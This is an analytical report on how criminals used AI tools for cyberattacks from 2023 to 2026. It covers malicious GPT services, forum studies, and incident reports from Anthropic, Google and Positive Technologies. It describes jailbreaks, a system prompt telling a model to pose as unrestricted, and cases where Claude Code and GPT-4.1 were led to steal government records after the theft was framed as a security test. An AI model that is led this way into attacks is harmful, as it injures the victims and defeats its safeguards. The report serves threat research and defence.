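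When Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for ransomware, it wrote a script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer and a ransom note giving the victim 72 hours to pay. Unit 42 called the script functional and warned that such tools could let novices mount attacks that once required skill. But one of its researchers said that such code usually needs manual changes to get past standard security software, according to Red Hot Cyber. Unit 42 also tested KawaiiGPT, a free tool that took less than five minutes to set up and wrote simpler attack scripts. Its developer claimed over 500 registered users, roughly as many as subscribed to WormGPT 4's Telegram channel.

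Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes WormGPT as "a generic dark-web trademark for unrestricted AI". Its analysts found that the modern versions shared no code with the original and were often basic wrappers around models such as Grok or Mixtral. They said that DarkGPT, EscapeGPT, WolfGPT and other names from 2023 were often short-lived labels for public models, though some did lift restrictions. A buyer in 2026 therefore learns almost nothing from the name, and even a good review may refer to a different product that no longer exists.

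### Inside a leaked service

On 1 December 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg published a study that included an analysis of one such service's leaked source code. Kommersant reported in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) that more than 4,000 people had registered for the service, which it did not name, and about 200 had paid.

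The service used an open Mistral model that drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. Its system prompt contained an instruction to pose as an AI without restrictions. The seller had advertised automatic port scanning, which finds the services on a computer that an attacker might reach over a network, and the generation of polymorphic viruses, but neither function existed. SecurityLab covered the case in *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (2026), roughly "Hackers got conned too".

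Source code is better evidence on this point than a test purchase, because it shows that nobody wrote the port scanner, while a buyer who can't get it to work may suspect a fault or a missing upgrade. The leak also gives a count of paying customers that doesn't come from the seller's publicity, which is rare. Only about one in twenty registered users paid, so the membership of a Telegram channel could greatly overstate how many customers a service has. The total of 200 paying customers happens to match what Last claimed for WormGPT three years earlier.

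Positive Technologies found general-purpose models on sale as specialised hacking AI for $60 to $700. Even at $60 each, 200 customers would have paid this seller $12,000 for a free model, some public articles and a prompt. The published findings do not cover what the customers did with the answers. Some may have given up when they did not get the port scanner, but others may have got a usable phishing email, since an ordinary Mistral model can write one.

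## How much these tools help criminals

An AI tool gives uplift to a criminal if it lets them do something they otherwise could not, or work faster or more cheaply. Kaspersky's counts of posts and stolen logins did not measure uplift. In the American version of the company's January 2024 release, Kaspersky's Alisa Kulishenko said that criminals' search for efficient ways to use language models was "fueling a trend of lowering the entry barrier into cybercrime", and that this might increase the number of attacks in some cases. But she thought chatbots were unlikely to "revolutionize the attack landscape, at least in 2024", because automated attacks often meet automated defences.

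These views are compatible, since a lower barrier could bring in more people to carry out the same basic attacks. Kaspersky was less reassuring in its longer report, *Shadowy innovation*, and expected sophisticated attacks to become possible soon.

### Kaspersky's later forecasts

By August 2025, Sergey Lozhkin, a head of research at Kaspersky, was calling AI "the shield" and "Dark AI" "the sword", according to Viet Nam News' *Nation-state APTs employ Dark AI, says Kaspersky expert* (2025). By Dark AI he meant unrestricted language models used for malicious purposes. He described malicious GPTs such as WormGPT as the most common malicious use of AI, and warned that state-backed hackers had started using language models too. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's announcement that it had disrupted more than 20 operations trying to misuse its tools. But those operators were using OpenAI's own models,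 which have restrictions, so the example is stronger evidence of the risk from mainstream products than from Dark AI.

In January 2026, Kaspersky (2026) predicted that attackers would use AI at most stages of an attack. It said they were already using language models to write code, set up infrastructure and automate routine tasks. It expected freely downloadable models to approach the best closed ones in many security tasks, and real-time face and voice swapping to remain a tool for advanced users.

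Kaspersky had therefore gone from doubting that AI would transform attacks within a year to expecting attackers to use AI in most parts of an attack. That forecast still does not mean AI will transform attacks, because AI can help at every stage without making an attack more likely to succeed. Kaspersky gave no estimate of how many more people could carry out an attack with AI.

### What criminals told one another

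Sophos read four criminal forums in 2023 and found little sign that AI had lowered the barrier to cybercrime. On two of them, it counted fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many members thought ChatGPT was overrated and useless for malware. Some worried that antivirus software would detect AI-written code more easily. One member of Exploit, a Russian-language forum, suspected that Microsoft might use criminals' generated code to improve its antivirus products, and would only touch ChatGPT "with heavy gloves". Others thought WormGPT and FraudGPT were scams.

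Novices were among the most eager to use these tools. On Hack Forums and BreachForums, they tried to write malware with ChatGPT, but often could not get past its refusals or understand the errors in the code it wrote. Members of the more professional forums mostly discussed what might be possible later. The administrator of one of these forums, XSS, set up a chatbot based on ChatGPT. When a user asked it to write a password-guessing tool, it refused and suggested that the user learn ethical hacking. Some criminals did find ChatGPT useful for routine programming, such as converting code from one language to another.

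Sophos returned to the subject in January 2025, in *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, and found only a small shift. One prominent Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year. A handful of criminals had added AI to their tools for spam, bulk email and searching large sets of data, but Sophos found no evidence that anyone was using it to develop new malware.

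By 2026, Sophos was describing AI as a prominent topic. Since January, it had seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. A criminal who pays for such skills presumably expects to profit from them, so these offers are better evidence of use than threads about jailbreaks. Sellers also advertised realistic voice bots for phone fraud, though Sophos had not validated many of the claims it saw.

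In 2023 a common complaint was that AI could not write malware. By 2026 some forum members feared that it would take work from professional malware writers. Others were still sceptical, even about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but decided not to release publicly. Anthropic judged that the model could find software flaws and combine them into attacks about as well as highly skilled human researchers. A different Sophos team wrote the 2026 report and gave no comparable post counts, so the growth in interest is hard to measure.

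### The Cambridge study

Hughes and colleagues used a much larger source, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, which goes back over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", found 808,526 threads, and kept the 97,895 from November 2022 onwards.

They then analysed 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from topics that software had identified. They used a language model to select the remaining 2,603, which seemed to concern AI-assisted programming. About 20% of these turned out to be irrelevant. They would also have been misleading on their own, because the other samples showed that criminals used AI far more often for other purposes. One researcher read over 20,000 further discussions.

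Novices gained little from these tools. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that people had succeeded in using malicious GPTs to learn to hack or to write working tools. Beginners could already get ready-made attack scripts, some of them free, so they had little need to write code. Many also valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot could not replace that company.

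Skilled members found mainstream assistants useful for routine programming, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. They knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. But the researchers found no credible account of a language model discovering a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving malware.

AI had the clearest effects on bots, spam and romance fraud, where criminals already relied on automation. It let romance scammers talk to more victims at once or make their fake identities more convincing. One scammer described replying with a cloned voice and, in a few cases, holding live video calls with a false face.

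Using AI did not necessarily lead to profits. Spammers were using it to produce more web pages partly because they had lost visitors to chatbots and Google's AI summaries. Some romance scammers complained that potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead. Small schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books, often made only a few hundred dollars a week.

AI did let unskilled people harass others. In 2023 one forum member was selling fake nude images of real people for $1 each. Buyers needed no technical skill, so this is a clear case of uplift, though it has little to do with hacking. Hughes and colleagues thought restrictions on mainstream models had some effect, because customers would not otherwise need paid services. Restrictions also frustrated people who wanted help with hacking. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and often stopped working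 within a week.

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and closely analysed another 575. From January, forum members had begun using Claude for programming on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers had. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and people who finished a project often failed to make money from it. Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI had not caused major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026.

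### Real attacks and AI companies' records

AI companies can see requests that never appear on a forum. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

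About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another within a victim's network, but work inside networks became more common during the year, including among people with low or medium skill.

The increase is hard to interpret. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so they are not a random sample even of the accounts it banned. It also said that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

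Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. This does not necessarily contradict the Cambridge finding that skilled users benefit most, because a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. Also, novices who gave up after a few bad answers would probably not have left enough detail to enter the sample.

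One group received the maximum score of 100. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out much of an espionage campaign autonomously, and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Hughes and colleagues pointed to criticism that such attempts had a high failure rate, which would limit the benefit, though some break-ins did succeed.

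Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. The program requested commands from a language model while it was running, which Google had not seen before in a live operation. Another program, probably written by criminals, was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code and avoid antivirus software. It closely resembles the self-changing malware that a forum member had discussed in Kaspersky's 2023 material, but Google judged that the program was still in development and could not yet compromise a device.

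In May 2026, Google reported stronger evidence that AI could help criminals do something difficult. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had prepared a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. It would have let someone with a valid password get past the second security check in a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped a mass attack.

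Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that AI was involved, but the criminals might have found the flaw without it. Hughes and colleagues found no success of this kind on the forums. Google still found that attackers mostly used language models as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting.

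Positive Technologies was cautious at first. Its report *ИИ в 2026* ("AI in 2026") described fully autonomous attacks as hypothetical and said state-linked and other well-trained groups gained the most. The company did not expect AI to let a novice carry out complex attacks straight away. The report also refers to a service as WormGPT, which is apparently the leaked service that the company later analysed without naming.

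However, AI was already contributing to serious attacks. In late 2025 and early 2026, attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to steal hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government bodies, presenting the work to the models as a legitimate security test. Positive Technologies said the models had greatly sped up the attack, but that standard precautions such as software updates and strong passwords could have removed the weaknesses it exploited.

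In November 2026, Positive Technologies announced that it had investigated an attack on a Russian company that AI agents had presumably carried out in full. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The agents reached more than ten machines and caused a leak of data from critical systems in about three hours, according to *Positive Technologies расследовала кибератаку с участием ИИ-агентов* (Илюхин, 2026). "Presumably" is the company's own word, so some human involvement remains possible.

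Positive Technologies has also reviewed 55 cases of AI-assisted attacks, five of them autonomous or nearly so. The company believes that victims keep most attacks secret, and unusual cases are more likely to attract attention, so this share of about 9% may not hold for AI-assisted attacks in general.

In October 2026, SecurityLab published figures from Positive Technologies' service for protecting web applications. Events with signs of AI use rose from 19 million to 31 million in the third quarter, and the share that were attempts to exploit vulnerabilities rose from 1.1% to 5.6%, so the number of these attempts increased about eightfold. The figures count attempts whether or not they succeeded. The company said the methods were not fundamentally new.

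### Experiments with beginners and experts

Properly measuring how much AI helps criminals requires comparing similar people with and without it. Forum posts and attack records don't allow this comparison, but hacking contests come somewhat closer. In a capture-the-flag contest, participants solve security problems in a controlled setting to find a hidden piece of text.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers one such contest, held in person. Experts wrote more detailed technical prompts and got better results, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. This supports the Cambridge finding that AI is most useful to people who are already skilled.

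*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives more support to Kulishenko's view. It examines how close AI could bring a novice with no penetration testing experience to the performance of people who had attempted a national contest. The researchers found that an AI agent made it easier to get started and seemed to speed up choosing a strategy. The study followed only one learner, whose experience may not be typical, and a contest, unlike a real crime, has a known solution and no police investigation. Still, an agent that suggests the next step could help beginners who don't know what to ask.

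People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are less reliable than experiments. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to make them more productive, but took 19% longer with it. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date, but the study is still a reason to distrust criminals who boast about AI, and perhaps also those who dismiss it.

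Progress in 2026 also makes older tests of AI's attacking ability less useful. In *ИИ в 2026*, Positive Technologies cited research in which AI tools, under realistic conditions, only occasionally got further than exploiting a company's web systems. Mythos Preview and the three-hour attack suggest this limit was already weakening. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but if downloadable models catch up, as Kaspersky expects, criminals will eventually have similar abilities without an AI company's permission.

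### Why the evidence points in different directions

Forum researchers and AI companies observe different people. Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge study, so they include many beginners and few of the most capable attackers. A skilled group doesn't need to ask strangers for advice or buy a malicious GPT. AI companies can observe such a group only if it uses their products and they detect the misuse. The companies can't monitor someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer.

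Timing also explains part of the disagreement. Sophos' first study and Lin and colleagues' purchases of malicious GPTs involved the much weaker models of 2023, so they provide little evidence about an agent in late 2026.

On these forums, a profitable technique normally leads to tutorials and services for sale, so Hughes and colleagues would expect to see a market in tools or training if AI were letting novices carry out serious attacks. This is a good answer to the objection that successful criminals keep quiet. The researchers also argue that programming was never the main obstacle for many criminals. These criminals have to find customers or victims, avoid bans and get the money out, and a better programming assistant does not solve most of those problems.

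But the lack of a market is weaker evidence when a mainstream company already offers the useful product. Hughes and colleagues also found that when forum members asked for certain automated bots, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. Criminal sellers may have little to add.

The attack records rarely show what would have happened without AI. Positive Technologies found that most successful AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar problems, such as weak passwords and outdated software, which a human attacker could also have exploited. But Denis Goydenko, who heads the company's incident response department, said that agents complete operations in minutes, leaving defenders less time to stop them. An attack that uses only old methods may therefore succeed because AI carries it out before anyone responds.
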